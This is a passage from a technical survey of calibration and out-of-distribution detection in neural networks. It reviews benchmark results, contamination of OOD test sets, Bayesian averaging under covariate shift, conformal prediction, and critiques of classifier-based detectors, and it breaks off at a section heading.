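For text, Ovadia and colleagues trained a classifier on ten topics from a newsgroup collection, then tested it on messages from ten other topics and on sentences from an unrelated collection. Every answer is wrong under these semantic shifts, so they measured how accuracy on a mix of familiar and new text rose with confidence. Ensembles did best, and only they consistently produced more spread-out probabilities on the new topics. Temperature scaling made little difference there.

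The advertising data, from the company Criteo, contain 37 million examples with 39 features each, and the task is to predict whether a user will click. Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the category values with random ones to imitate how product codes and similar categories appear and disappear over time. Temperature scaling did worse than no correction, with a 75th-percentile ECE of 0.149 against 0.135. This may be because the original network was slightly underconfident, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made it more confident about everything, including the scrambled data. Dropout had the lowest ECE, 0.116. Even the ensemble had a slightly worse ECE than the plain network, although it had a better Brier score and, over most of the range, did better on the reliability term of that score, which also measures calibration.

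The last test used the DNA fragments from Ren and colleagues' work, with unknown bacteria mixed into the test data. Among answers given with at least 90% confidence, even the best method, the ensemble, was right less than 65% of the time. This figure combines overconfidence on known bacteria with failure to recognise unknown ones, and both mislead a user who trusts the 90%. Any answer about an unknown class is wrong, so a method that recognised the unknown bacteria would have given them low confidence and kept them out of this group.

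### How far artificial damage can be trusted

Ovadia and colleagues' image results come from computer-generated corruptions and from networks that were small even then, trained from scratch on a single dataset. In *Trust Issues*, Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020) argue that such corruptions are not enough to judge a method for use in health care. They trained networks on intensive-care records to predict death in hospital, and tested whether uncertainty scores could pick out unfamiliar patients. This is OOD detection rather than calibration, but the methods were mostly the same as those Ovadia and colleagues tested.

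In one test, Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a single measurement by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The AUROC of most methods fell below 0.5 as the factor grew, so the networks were more certain about absurd values than about real ones. The likely reason is that ReLU networks grow more confident far from the training data, as Hein and colleagues proved. A typing error in a medical record can be arbitrarily large, whereas pixel values are bounded. In another test, Ulmer and colleagues left whole groups of patients out of training, such as those with epilepsy or planned admissions. The methods detected only newborns, who differed most from the other patients. Real shifts can evidently be harder to detect than the strong blur and noise of the image benchmarks.

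### Better calibration from newer architectures

Minderer and colleagues asked whether the poor calibration of the 2017 and 2019 networks came from their designs. They measured 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and shifted versions of it, including corrupted pictures, newly collected photographs, and drawings and sculptures of the same classes. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers, which both divide an image into patches, were more accurate and better calibrated than older networks. Temperature scaling didn't remove the difference in calibration. The newer networks' calibration still got worse with corruption, but slowly enough that Minderer and colleagues consider the loss of accuracy the bigger practical problem.

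Within most model families, larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, as Guo and colleagues had found, but better calibrated under strong shifts. The amount of pretraining data had no consistent effect. Increasing it from 1.3 million to 300 million images left one ResNet's ECE after temperature scaling at 0.0185. Minderer and colleagues therefore suspect that architecture is important.

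Minderer and colleagues also found that the networks with the best combination of accuracy and calibration on ImageNet remained the best on the shifted sets. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that good calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to shifted data. The findings are compatible because Ovadia and colleagues compared methods applied to the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. Calibration on familiar data therefore gives some guidance for choosing a network, but much less for choosing a correction to apply to it.

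When accuracy and calibration conflict, accuracy may deserve priority. Minderer and colleagues compared two ResNets, one with an error rate 8 percentage points lower and the other with an ECE 0.009 lower, in a setting where refusing to answer carries a smaller penalty than making a mistake. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless it refused more than 70% of the inputs.

### Nearly exact Bayesian networks

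The Bayesian methods in the 2019 comparison may also have done poorly because they were crude approximations. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tested this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples weights from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They used 512 specialised chips, and a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 took as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, so the method was useful for research but not practical for general use.

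On images similar to the training data, the nearly exact Bayesian average had better accuracy and likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks, with about the same ECE. It was also slightly better at detecting OOD images. But on corrupted CIFAR-10 images it was the worst method tested, and under strong corruption it did worse than even a single ordinary network. With the strongest pixelation, the Bayesian average classified 44% of the images correctly and the single network 69%. The comparison on corrupted images used accuracy and likelihood, neither of which isolates calibration, but it shows that a closer approximation to the posterior isn't necessarily safer under shift.

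Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain the result with handwritten digits. In the MNIST collection, the pixels at the edges are always black, which means a value of zero. A weight attached to such a pixel is always multiplied by zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction. The data therefore say nothing about it, and its posterior is the same as its prior:

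p(w | D) = p(w).

Each network drawn from the posterior has random weights on the edge pixels. If noise at test time makes those pixels bright, the random weights start to affect the output. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and 100 edge pixels go from 0 to 1, the input to a first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10, which can easily exceed the digit's own contribution.

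Ordinary training avoids this because weight decay pulls useless weights towards zero, so the network ignores the edge pixels however bright they are. The same happens in each member of a deep ensemble. Monte Carlo dropout, which modifies ordinary training only slightly, also avoids most of the damage.

Dead pixels are the simplest case of a problem that arises whenever some weighted sum of the pixels is constant across the training data, since the data then leave the weights in that direction undetermined. If this explanation is right, noise should do more damage than rotation, because noise breaks these regularities and rotation mostly preserves them, and it did in the experiments. Izmailov and colleagues also added noise only along the directions in which the MNIST images vary least. This noise badly damaged the Bayesian average but hardly affected the single network.

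In a sense the Bayesian calculation does nothing wrong, since the training data really do not determine what a bright edge pixel means. The fault lies in the prior, which treats all weights alike and so leaves out the reasonable belief that pixels without information should be ignored. Izmailov and colleagues tested a prior that puts this belief in, giving the first-layer weights the covariance

αΣ + εI,

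where Σ is the covariance of the training inputs, α sets the overall scale, I is the identity matrix and ε is a small number. Weights along directions in which the data never vary then stay close to zero. This made the Bayesian average competitive with deep ensembles on many of the corruptions, though with altered contrast it still did worse than a single network.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which outputs a set of classes, also relies on held-back data. To get 90% coverage from a cat-dog-truck network, meaning that 90% of the sets contain the right class, one can proceed as follows:

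1. Hold back n labelled pictures that the network was not trained on.
2. Give each a score s = 1 − p(correct class), which is high when the network gave the correct class a low probability.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 · (n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new picture, output every class whose probability is at least 1 − q.

Suppose n is 99, so that the threshold is the 90th smallest score. The new picture also has a score, although nobody can compute it without the label. If the picture is of the same kind as the held-back ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. So there is a 90% chance that the score is among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the correct class. The argument works for any network, however badly calibrated, but a poor network produces larger sets.

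Here, "no different in kind" means that the 100 pictures are exchangeable, so every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled pack, even though they are not independent. Ninety-nine sharp photographs followed by a blurred one are not exchangeable. If the network gives the correct class a probability of at least 1 − q for only 60% of blurred pictures, coverage on those pictures is 60%, and nothing in the output shows the change. Coverage is zero for pictures of a fox, because fox is not one of the trained classes and so no set can contain the right answer.

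Under covariate shift, one can recover the guarantee by weighting the held-back pictures according to how much more common each kind of input is in the new data than in the old. This works only if one knows those ratios and every kind of new input already occurs in the old data. If the held-back set has no blurred pictures, for example, no weighting can make up for them. Conformal prediction thus has the same weakness as temperature scaling, because both learn a correction from held-back data and assume that later inputs resemble those data.

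### Later networks and natural shifts

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, newer image classifiers pretrained on a large version of ImageNet, were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet pictures, whereas the networks of 2017 were overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while an older vision transformer had an accuracy of 81.8% and an ECE of 0.038. As corruption increased, the newer networks' ECE and accuracy both fell. On a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the newer networks' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older networks rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

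Much of this apparent reversal of the 2019 result comes from two errors cancelling. Shifts still made the newer networks more confident relative to their accuracy, though less so than the older ones. Suppose a network is right on 86% of clean pictures with an average confidence of 77%, and corruption lowers these figures to 70% and 68%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 2 only because the network started out underconfident. Temperature scaling removes that underconfidence, so it can no longer offset the effect of the shift. Scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE on clean pictures from 0.094 to 0.016, but under the strongest corruptions it raised EVA's by 0.034.

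The pattern did not hold for medical images either. When Hekler and colleagues retrained ConvNeXt and BEiT on pictures of skin lesions and corrupted the test pictures, the ECE rose along with the error rate, as it had for older networks. They conclude that robustness on ImageNet comes from training, especially pretraining on large amounts of similar data, and not from architecture. Minderer and colleagues had leaned towards architecture as the explanation. Neither comparison settles the question, since the networks Hekler and colleagues compared differ in design, data and training method.

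Corrupted versions of CIFAR are still a standard test. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) uses them to show that a new training method has a lower ECE than most competing methods at every level of corruption. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) collected natural shifts instead. They trained 420 networks on eight tasks in which the test data came from sources such as a different mammography scanner, a laboratory that stains tissue differently, or wildlife cameras in new places.

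Two of their results support the earlier work. Ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated under shift than single networks, whatever correction was used. Networks fine-tuned from large pretrained models such as CLIP were much better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and an additional test suggested that this was due to pretraining rather than model size. Ensembles of fine-tuned networks did best. Some methods designed for shifted data offered no clear advantage over simple ones.

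Roschewitz and colleagues found that the best correction for single networks was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the held-back data before fitting temperature scaling. The number of photographs was about a tenth the size of the original set. Ordinary temperature scaling fitted on this mixture was at least as good under shift as a more elaborate method designed for the purpose, even for medical scans that look nothing like textures. The textures probably help by raising the fitted temperature, which makes the network less confident about everything. That would also explain why calibration on familiar data got worse in several tasks. For ensembles, the textures often made calibration worse under shift too, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the confidence enough.

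The order of temperature scaling and averaging involves the same trade-off. Scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data, while scaling the average gave better calibration on familiar data in most of the tasks. If each member is well calibrated on familiar data, their average is usually a little underconfident there, so a shift can raise confidence somewhat before the average becomes overconfident. A user who expects shifts has to accept some underconfidence on familiar data and guess how much is needed.

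Temperature scaling fitted on clean data can fail when the data shift. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests large pretrained models for satellite images under increasing cloud. Under heavy cloud, one group of models had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.400, which was 0.403 after temperature scaling fitted on clear images. Ensembles reduced the error only partly. Replacing the last layer with a Gaussian process, which becomes less certain far from its training data, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud at a similar accuracy.

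## How well detectors perform now, and whether better classifiers help

Measuring how well a detector finds new classes requires images that show none of the trained classes, in addition to the labelled test data that is enough to measure calibration. Such images are surprisingly hard to collect. Many early results on OOD detection are unreliable because researchers chose these images badly or tuned their methods on them.

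### Faults in the early benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues compared the tests in more than a hundred papers and found that researchers often tuned their methods on the test outliers, as they did with ODIN and the Mahalanobis method. Papers also combined the same training data with different OOD collections, so readers could not compare the results. Some collections contained resized photographs with visible artefacts, which made detection trivial. In the first version of OpenOOD, the predecessor of Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, so methods trained on them faced an ordinary classification problem.

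A more basic fault is that many "OOD" pictures show classes the classifier was trained on. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random pictures from each of the collections commonly used to test ImageNet classifiers. The share containing something from an ImageNet class was 59.5% in Places (scenes), 57.0% in Species (wildlife photographs), 41.6% in SSB-hard (ImageNet-21K classes that resemble the trained ones) and 25.6% in Textures. Only OpenImage-O, with 4.9%, and a set of plant pictures from the website iNaturalist, with 2.5%, were nearly clean.

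Some of these overlaps are visible in the class names. For example, Places has a class "hayfield" and ImageNet has a class "hay". Others appear only in the pictures. Photographs of the texture "striped", for instance, often show a zebra, which is an ImageNet class.

Contamination of this kind can penalise a better network. One test picture shows a flying fox in front of some oranges, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to detect an outlier. An older ResNet-50 misclassified the scene as a squirrel monkey, but with low confidence, which counted as a success. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated pictures from Species, the transformer's FPR@95 fell by 25.6 percentage points with MSP and by 33.2 with the Mahalanobis distance. The contamination had made both detectors look worse and hidden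 part of the difference between them.

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, a collection of 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture themselves. They left out doubtful cases such as Sumatran orangutans, because ImageNet's class has both the general name "orangutan" and the Latin name of the Bornean species.

Sorting the pictures into classes also shows failures that an average over all 64 classes would hide. The best combination in their tests, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confuse with sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which they confuse with bagels.

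### What OpenOOD v1.5 found

OpenOOD v1.5 fixed many of these problems. Zhang and colleagues tuned each method on separate outliers whose classes do not appear in the test, made sure the training and test outliers shared no classes, and removed more than a thousand overlapping images from each of two datasets used with CIFAR. Every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector can't succeed merely by recognising a different style of photograph.

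The table gives the AUROC of selected methods for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. KNN measures the distance from an input's features to those of the nearest training examples. ReAct caps unusually large feature values. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest. LogitNorm trains the network with logits scaled to a fixed length.

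| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| ODIN | 0.829 | 0.880 | 0.748 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |
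| LogitNorm | 0.923 | 0.967 | 0.746 | 0.915 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | – | – |

No method was best everywhere. ASH was the best of these on ImageNet and the worst on CIFAR-10. Methods that change training did best on the small datasets, while post-hoc detectors applied to an ordinary network did best on ImageNet. Without its original tuning, ODIN was worse than MSP in three of the four columns.

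Progress on ImageNet was also uneven. From MSP (2016) to ASH (2023), far-OOD AUROC rose by 0.105 but near-OOD AUROC rose by only 0.022. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. Ordinary data augmentation, which trains the network on altered copies of its images, helped more than most of the new scores. The augmentation method AugMix, combined with ASH, reached a near-OOD AUROC of 0.822, the highest in the comparison.

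Outlier exposure worked best when the training outliers resembled the test outliers. On CIFAR-100 it had the highest near-OOD AUROC, 0.883, because one of the near-OOD datasets was similar to its training outliers. Its far-OOD AUROC was 0.814, lower than KNN's, even though KNN uses no training outliers.

The repair was incomplete, because OpenOOD v1.5 still uses SSB-hard and Textures. If 41.6% of the images in SSB-hard show classes the model was trained on, a detector that scores them like any other familiar image will rank them correctly only half the time. Its AUROC would be about 0.79 even if it handled all the other images perfectly. SSB-hard accounts for half of the ImageNet near-OOD result, so some of the slow progress there may be due to flaws in the test.

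The project's public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), covers six benchmarks, and later papers still use its protocol. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports results for SCALE, another method that adjusts a network's features before computing an energy-like score. With the ResNet-50, SCALE had an AUROC of 0.774 on SSB-hard and 0.854 on NINCO, compared with 0.721 and 0.800 for MSP. These results are clearly better than ASH's average. But with a DenseNet-121, SCALE's advantage over MSP on SSB-hard shrank from 0.053 to 0.016.

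### Whether more accurate classifiers detect better

If detection improved along with accuracy, ordinary progress in classification would make special detectors unnecessary. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argued for stronger classifiers. According to *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022), the best method then for telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 images was an ensemble of pretrained vision transformers with the Mahalanobis distance. Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that networks with higher accuracy on the trained classes were also better at detecting images from new classes.

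Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, point out that such comparisons usually mix networks of different designs and sizes. They therefore compared 56 networks of one design, ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. They tested 21 detectors on each network, using eight OOD datasets that ranged from SSB-hard and NINCO to handwritten digits and synthetic patterns.

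Among networks no more accurate than the standard ResNet-50 (76.19%), detection tended to improve with accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.38. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.) Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08, and over all the networks it was 0.04.

The rise is weaker evidence for the claim than it looks. Most of the networks below the baseline were adversarially trained, which lowers accuracy and also compresses the differences between logits that many detectors depend on. The rise may therefore be a side effect of adversarial training rather than a benefit of accuracy. A correlation of −0.08 is also too weak to suggest that accuracy does much harm. Above the baseline, accuracy seems almost useless for predicting how well a network of this design will detect new classes.

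Part of the link reported earlier may come from how MSP works. In tests by Krumpl and colleagues, MSP separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar images with an AUROC of 0.907. For misclassified familiar images, the AUROC was 0.677, because these images tend to have low confidence too. If these two figures stayed fixed while accuracy rose from 76% to 86%, the overall AUROC would rise from about 0.85 to 0.875 only because there would be fewer misclassified images. The scores of the OOD images would be no different. For KNN the two figures were 0.891 and 0.840, so accuracy matters much less. For GRAM, which looks for abnormal patterns in how the features of several layers vary together, both were 0.897.

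Modern training methods also affected some detectors more than others. One such method, MixUp, trains a network on blends of two images. Krumpl and colleagues found that these methods compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, so the values for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Performance fell most for SCALE and ReAct, which rely on particular patterns of activation, and hardly changed for GRAM.

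In an analysis of the variation in AUROC, the kind of OOD image accounted for 34% and the particular pairing of network and detector for 21%, far more than either the network or the detector by itself. Several detectors, including SCALE, ASH and ReAct, did best or nearly best on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop and test them. The top method on a leaderboard may therefore be mediocre when applied to a network trained in another way.

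Rankings also depend on how researchers set up the comparison. GRAM had the second-best average rank in Krumpl and colleagues' tests, but in OpenOOD v1.5 its near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet was 0.617, far below that of MSP. The two projects used different implementations of GRAM, and Krumpl and colleagues included digits and synthetic patterns among their test images. Either difference could explain the discrepancy.

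### Scale and pretraining

Krumpl and colleagues kept the architecture fixed, which let them isolate the effect of training but left open what happens with larger networks or more training data. Other comparisons give some evidence on this, though they vary several factors at once.

Bitterwolf and colleagues tested networks of many designs on NINCO. With MSP, more accurate networks generally accepted a smaller share of the OOD images. This relation disappeared when they chose the best detector for each network. Networks trained only on the thousand ImageNet classes performed about equally well, whatever their accuracy, while most networks pretrained on the 21,000 classes of ImageNet-21K did better. One of these, BiT, had an accuracy of only 82% but beat every network without pretraining.

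ImageNet-21K contains some of the classes in NINCO, so those classes were not new to the pretrained networks. But Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining did not help noticeably more with them than with the other classes.

More pretraining data did not always help. Several networks pretrained on larger collections, including some based on CLIP, were among the most accurate in the comparison but detected out-of-distribution inputs surprisingly poorly. Zhang and colleagues also found that two transformers with about 81% accuracy did no better at detection than the ResNet-50 with 76%. But a classifier built on DINOv2, a network pretrained on images without labels, beat an ordinary transformer of the same size in every detection test. The kind of pretraining seems to matter more than accuracy or the amount of data.

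### Outliers from inside ImageNet

Rozumnyi and colleagues built Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, from mistakes in ImageNet's validation set. Even a clean collection such as NINCO comes from sources other than ImageNet, so its photographs may differ in style, and a detector could exploit the difference. Fi-ImageNet-1k avoids this problem because its images come from ImageNet itself.

They started from ReImageNet, a project that relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. For each of these, two annotators independently studied five kinds of evidence:

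- a description by the language model GPT-5.4
- the results of a reverse image search
- the original label
- the trained classes that a vision-language model ranked as closest
- the trained classes that people often confused with the original label

If the two annotators disagreed, a third joined them, and the image received a verdict only if all three agreed. An image counted as OOD only if it showed something the annotators could name and no trained class appeared anywhere in it. One such image, which ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray, shows a fish called a Denison barb.

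Of the images, 655 passed, 962 contained a trained class, and 980 remained ambiguous. People evidently find this task hard too, since the new annotators found a trained class in 197 of the 474 images that ReImageNet's annotators had marked as belonging to no ImageNet class. The 655 images that passed cover 522 different things, and 358 of them show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or a similar instrument.

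The table shows results for EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight classifiers that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested. They tried 21 detectors and report the best one for each collection and measure. The second column comes from Bitterwolf and colleagues' inspection.

| OOD images | Share showing trained classes | FPR@95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.998 |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 0.988 |
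| NINCO | removed | 16.9% | 0.967 |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 0.941 |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 0.927 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 0.833 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | removed | 65.0% | 0.842 |

The same network can thus perform very differently depending on the test. It accepted about one in eighty of the plants but two in three of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images. The margin of error is less than four percentage points, so the small number of images does not explain the difference. By AUROC, though, ImageNet-1K-OOD was slightly harder, and some of that difficulty must come from its contamination.

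EVA02-L's AUROC of 0.927 on SSB-hard is well above the 0.79 that an otherwise perfect detector would get if it scored the contaminated pictures as familiar. The network must therefore score many of those pictures as less familiar than ordinary ImageNet photographs. This is probably because EVA02-L was also trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the SSB-hard pictures, where many of them have their own labels.

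No classifier did much better than the ResNet-50 on Fi-ImageNet-1k. The ResNet-50's lowest FPR@95 was 80.2%, and the lowest overall was 64.4%, from a classifier built on DINOv3-7B with a variant of the normalised Mahalanobis distance. That improvement of 16 percentage points is small given that DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many weights and learned from far more images. A vision transformer with 87 million weights, about 1.3% as many as DINOv3-7B, reached 69.0%.

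The collection is unusually difficult because it contains only images that had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels, so these figures do not measure how often detectors miss new classes in general. ImageNet's makers collected the training and validation images in much the same way, so the training set probably contains similar mistakes, and the networks may have learned from other fish mislabelled "electric ray". The 655 images are literally in-distribution, because they come from the process that produced the training data. They count as OOD only if the term means that an image's correct label is not among the trained classes.

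### Supplying the missing names

Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight vision-language models not specially trained on ImageNet. Using only the names of the thousand trained classes, these models did worse than most of the classifiers, with an FPR@95 between 71.8% and 87.0%. The team then added negative labels with the NegLabel score, varying only the list of names.

| Negative labels | SigLIP2-g, FPR@95 | Average of eight models |
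|---|---|---|
| None | 71.8% | 77.8% |
| 5,000 WordNet entries unlike the trained classes | 68.9% | 74.6% |
| 500 outlier names from a language model (EOE) | 64.6% | 70.2% |
| About 19,600 close relatives of the trained classes | 51.3% | 58.6% |
| WordNet entries and close relatives together | 51.2% | 58.8% |
| The 522 correct names | 6.0% | 13.8% |

They got the close relatives by prompting a language model for 20 similar things for each trained class, then removing any that were trained classes. This list beat WordNet and EOE with every model, and adding the WordNet entries to it made almost no difference on average. The WordNet list probably did worse because NegLabel's selection rule tends to discard such close relatives. A recent detector of this type, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026), has a similar gap between easy and hard images, with an AUROC of 0.967 on Textures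 but 0.842 on NINCO.

The method in the last row can't be used in practice, because it requires knowing in advance what the outliers will be. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from its results that the models' representations are good enough and that the missing names are the obstacle. It seems clear that the models can tell most of these images apart when they have the right names. But the average gap of 45 percentage points may overstate how much the missing names matter. The correct list is short, whereas the generated list contains thousands of extra names that closely resemble the trained classes. A familiar photograph can match one of those by accident, which lowers its score and forces a more lenient threshold. Adding the 522 correct names to the 19,600 generated ones would show how much of the gap comes from missing names and how much from unnecessary ones.

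### Detectors for materials

Almost all of these methods come from image classification. *MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested whether they also work for networks that predict properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index. These networks represent a material as a graph of atoms and their connections, and output a number instead of a class. Laboratories use them to choose which new materials to simulate or make, so unfamiliar inputs are normal, and a bad prediction can waste an expensive experiment.

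Yu and colleagues split each of five materials datasets in two using 15 rules based on composition or crystal structure, such as oxides versus everything else. They trained on the larger group and used the smaller one as the OOD test. They used four network designs and dropped cases with too few OOD materials, which left 264 settings. They then applied 15 post-hoc detectors, including KNN and versions of the Mahalanobis distance and ReAct, to the networks' features.

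All 15 detectors performed close to chance, with average AUROCs between 0.496 and 0.531. This may be partly because these networks never learned to separate classes, so their features do not form the clusters that many image detectors rely on.

To test whether the features contained usable information, Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on them with the correct ID and OOD labels. In some settings these supervised classifiers were almost perfect, so a better detector might extract that information. But their median AUROC was about 0.5. In most settings the features appear to have lost the difference between ID and OOD inputs, at least in any form a simple classifier can use, and a better post-hoc score would not help. The distinction between these two kinds of failure is less certain for whole datasets. Two of the five met the researchers' threshold for detectors missing available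 information when the comparison was with the average detector, but neither did when it was with the best one.

Some of the failures may also be harmless. The networks' predictions were worse on the OOD materials in only 153 of the 264 settings, and in the others there was little reason to reject those materials. Where predictions got worse, detectors based on distance or density tended to do better the more the error grew. Yu and colleagues also used the detectors' scores to decide which predictions to discard. This removed large errors somewhat more often than discarding at random, but it achieved at most 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

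## Whether a classifier can recognise what it was never taught to distinguish

In most of the materials networks, even a classifier given the correct answers could not find the difference between ID and OOD inputs in the features. Li and colleagues argue that one should expect this from networks trained only on familiar data, and that no better detection score can repair it. Their argument has four premises:

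1. Training rewards a classifier only for features that help it tell the known classes apart.
2. A detector based on features, such as the Mahalanobis distance, measures whether those features are unusual.
3. A detector based on logits, such as MSP, measures how unsure the network is about which known label applies.
4. An input from a new class can have ordinary features and an apparently clear label, while a familiar input can have unusual features or several suitable labels.

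So neither kind of detector measures whether an input comes from a different distribution. Li and colleagues call using such classifiers for OOD detection "a wholly misspecified enterprise".

The premises are hard to dispute, but they support a weaker conclusion. Training doesn't reward a classifier for learning what separates new classes from old ones, but the classifier may learn this by accident. An ImageNet network has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog, and many of the features it needs for this could also help it recognise a fox. Experiments are needed to show how often this happens.

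### Features that overlap

Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks from CIFAR-10 with 95% accuracy. The Mahalanobis distance separated images of dogs, which the network had not been trained on, from images of the three training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537, because the features of dogs lay almost entirely among those of cats. Presumably fur and four legs are enough to distinguish cats from aeroplanes and trucks, so the network didn't need to learn more about cats.

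A classifier can mistake a new class for a known one even when the two don't resemble each other. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

Two or three classes are an extreme case, so Li and colleagues also examined networks trained on ImageNet. Their outliers came from Textures, iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from the larger ImageNet-21K that show none of the thousand trained classes. For each network and outlier set, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on features correctly labelled as ID or OOD, and tested it on held-out images. No real detector has these labels, so they call the oracle's remaining error (1 minus its AUROC) irreducible. This error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD for the largest network they tested, a giant vision transformer pretrained with DINOv2.

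The 5% is better read as an estimate of how much a linear classifier cannot recover from the last layer of features, so "irreducible" is too strong a word. The oracle uses only that layer and can only draw a flat boundary, whereas the Mahalanobis distance draws a curved one. If familiar inputs had values between −1 and 1 on some feature and outliers lay equally often above and below that range, the oracle would do no better than chance, while a distance would separate them perfectly.

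Even where the features contain the difference, a detector has to use the ones that reveal it. Li and colleagues reduced the features of four ImageNet networks to the 32 to 256 directions in which ID and OOD images together varied most, choosing the number that gave the best detection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect ImageNet-OOD images made Textures and iNaturalist images harder to detect. Choosing the directions also requires examples of the outliers, and ODIN's tuning was criticised for the same reason.

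### Confidence about the wrong question

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several trained classes, for example a desk with a computer and a cup. A network is rightly uncertain which label to give such an image, even though the image resembles its training data. When Li and colleagues used logit-based scores to separate these images from ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was only around 0.6. The scores mostly cannot distinguish uncertainty between known labels from uncertainty caused by a new class.

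A classifier can also make the opposite error and answer confidently on an outlier. Li and colleagues' main example is the "striped" class of Textures, on which every logit-based score they tried performed at about chance level. However, Bitterwolf and colleagues found zebras in these pictures, which weakens the example because the network may be recognising a zebra correctly.

In their wider survey, which does not depend on stripes, MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5% across 14 networks and the three outlier collections, and the energy score and two similar scores averaged more than 60%. These are simple scores, however, and better detectors exist. On iNaturalist, a ResNet-50 with MSP had an FPR@95 of 70%, compared with about 1% for the best detector in Rozumnyi and colleagues' tests of EVA02-L.

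Li and colleagues found the same problem in text. They used BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least 95% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions, passed as familiar. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so this is covariate shift, and accepting an example is a mistake only if the model answers it wrongly.

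### Repairs that depend on the outliers

Li and colleagues combined features and confidence by adding a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP. The sum improved detection for some networks on Textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. The logits are computed from the features, so if a new input has the same features as a familiar one, it also has the same logits, and neither score can separate the two.

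Adding an extra class for outliers worked only for outliers similar to those in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the example outliers. The network then recognised bottles and cans as outliers, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure about example outliers, can have the less visible effect of making it worse at recognising unusual pictures of its trained classes, such as a blurred dog. A CIFAR-10 network trained this way detected most collections of new classes better, though not handwritten digits. But its accuracy on covariate-shifted pictures of the trained classes, either corrupted or taken from other datasets, fell by more than 10%, seemingly because it had learned to be unsure about a wide range of unusual pictures. Its accuracy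 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues had measured almost no loss there. The loss evidently varies with the training setup, so it is worth measuring first if blurred images are expected more often than new classes.

### What a perfect density model would miss

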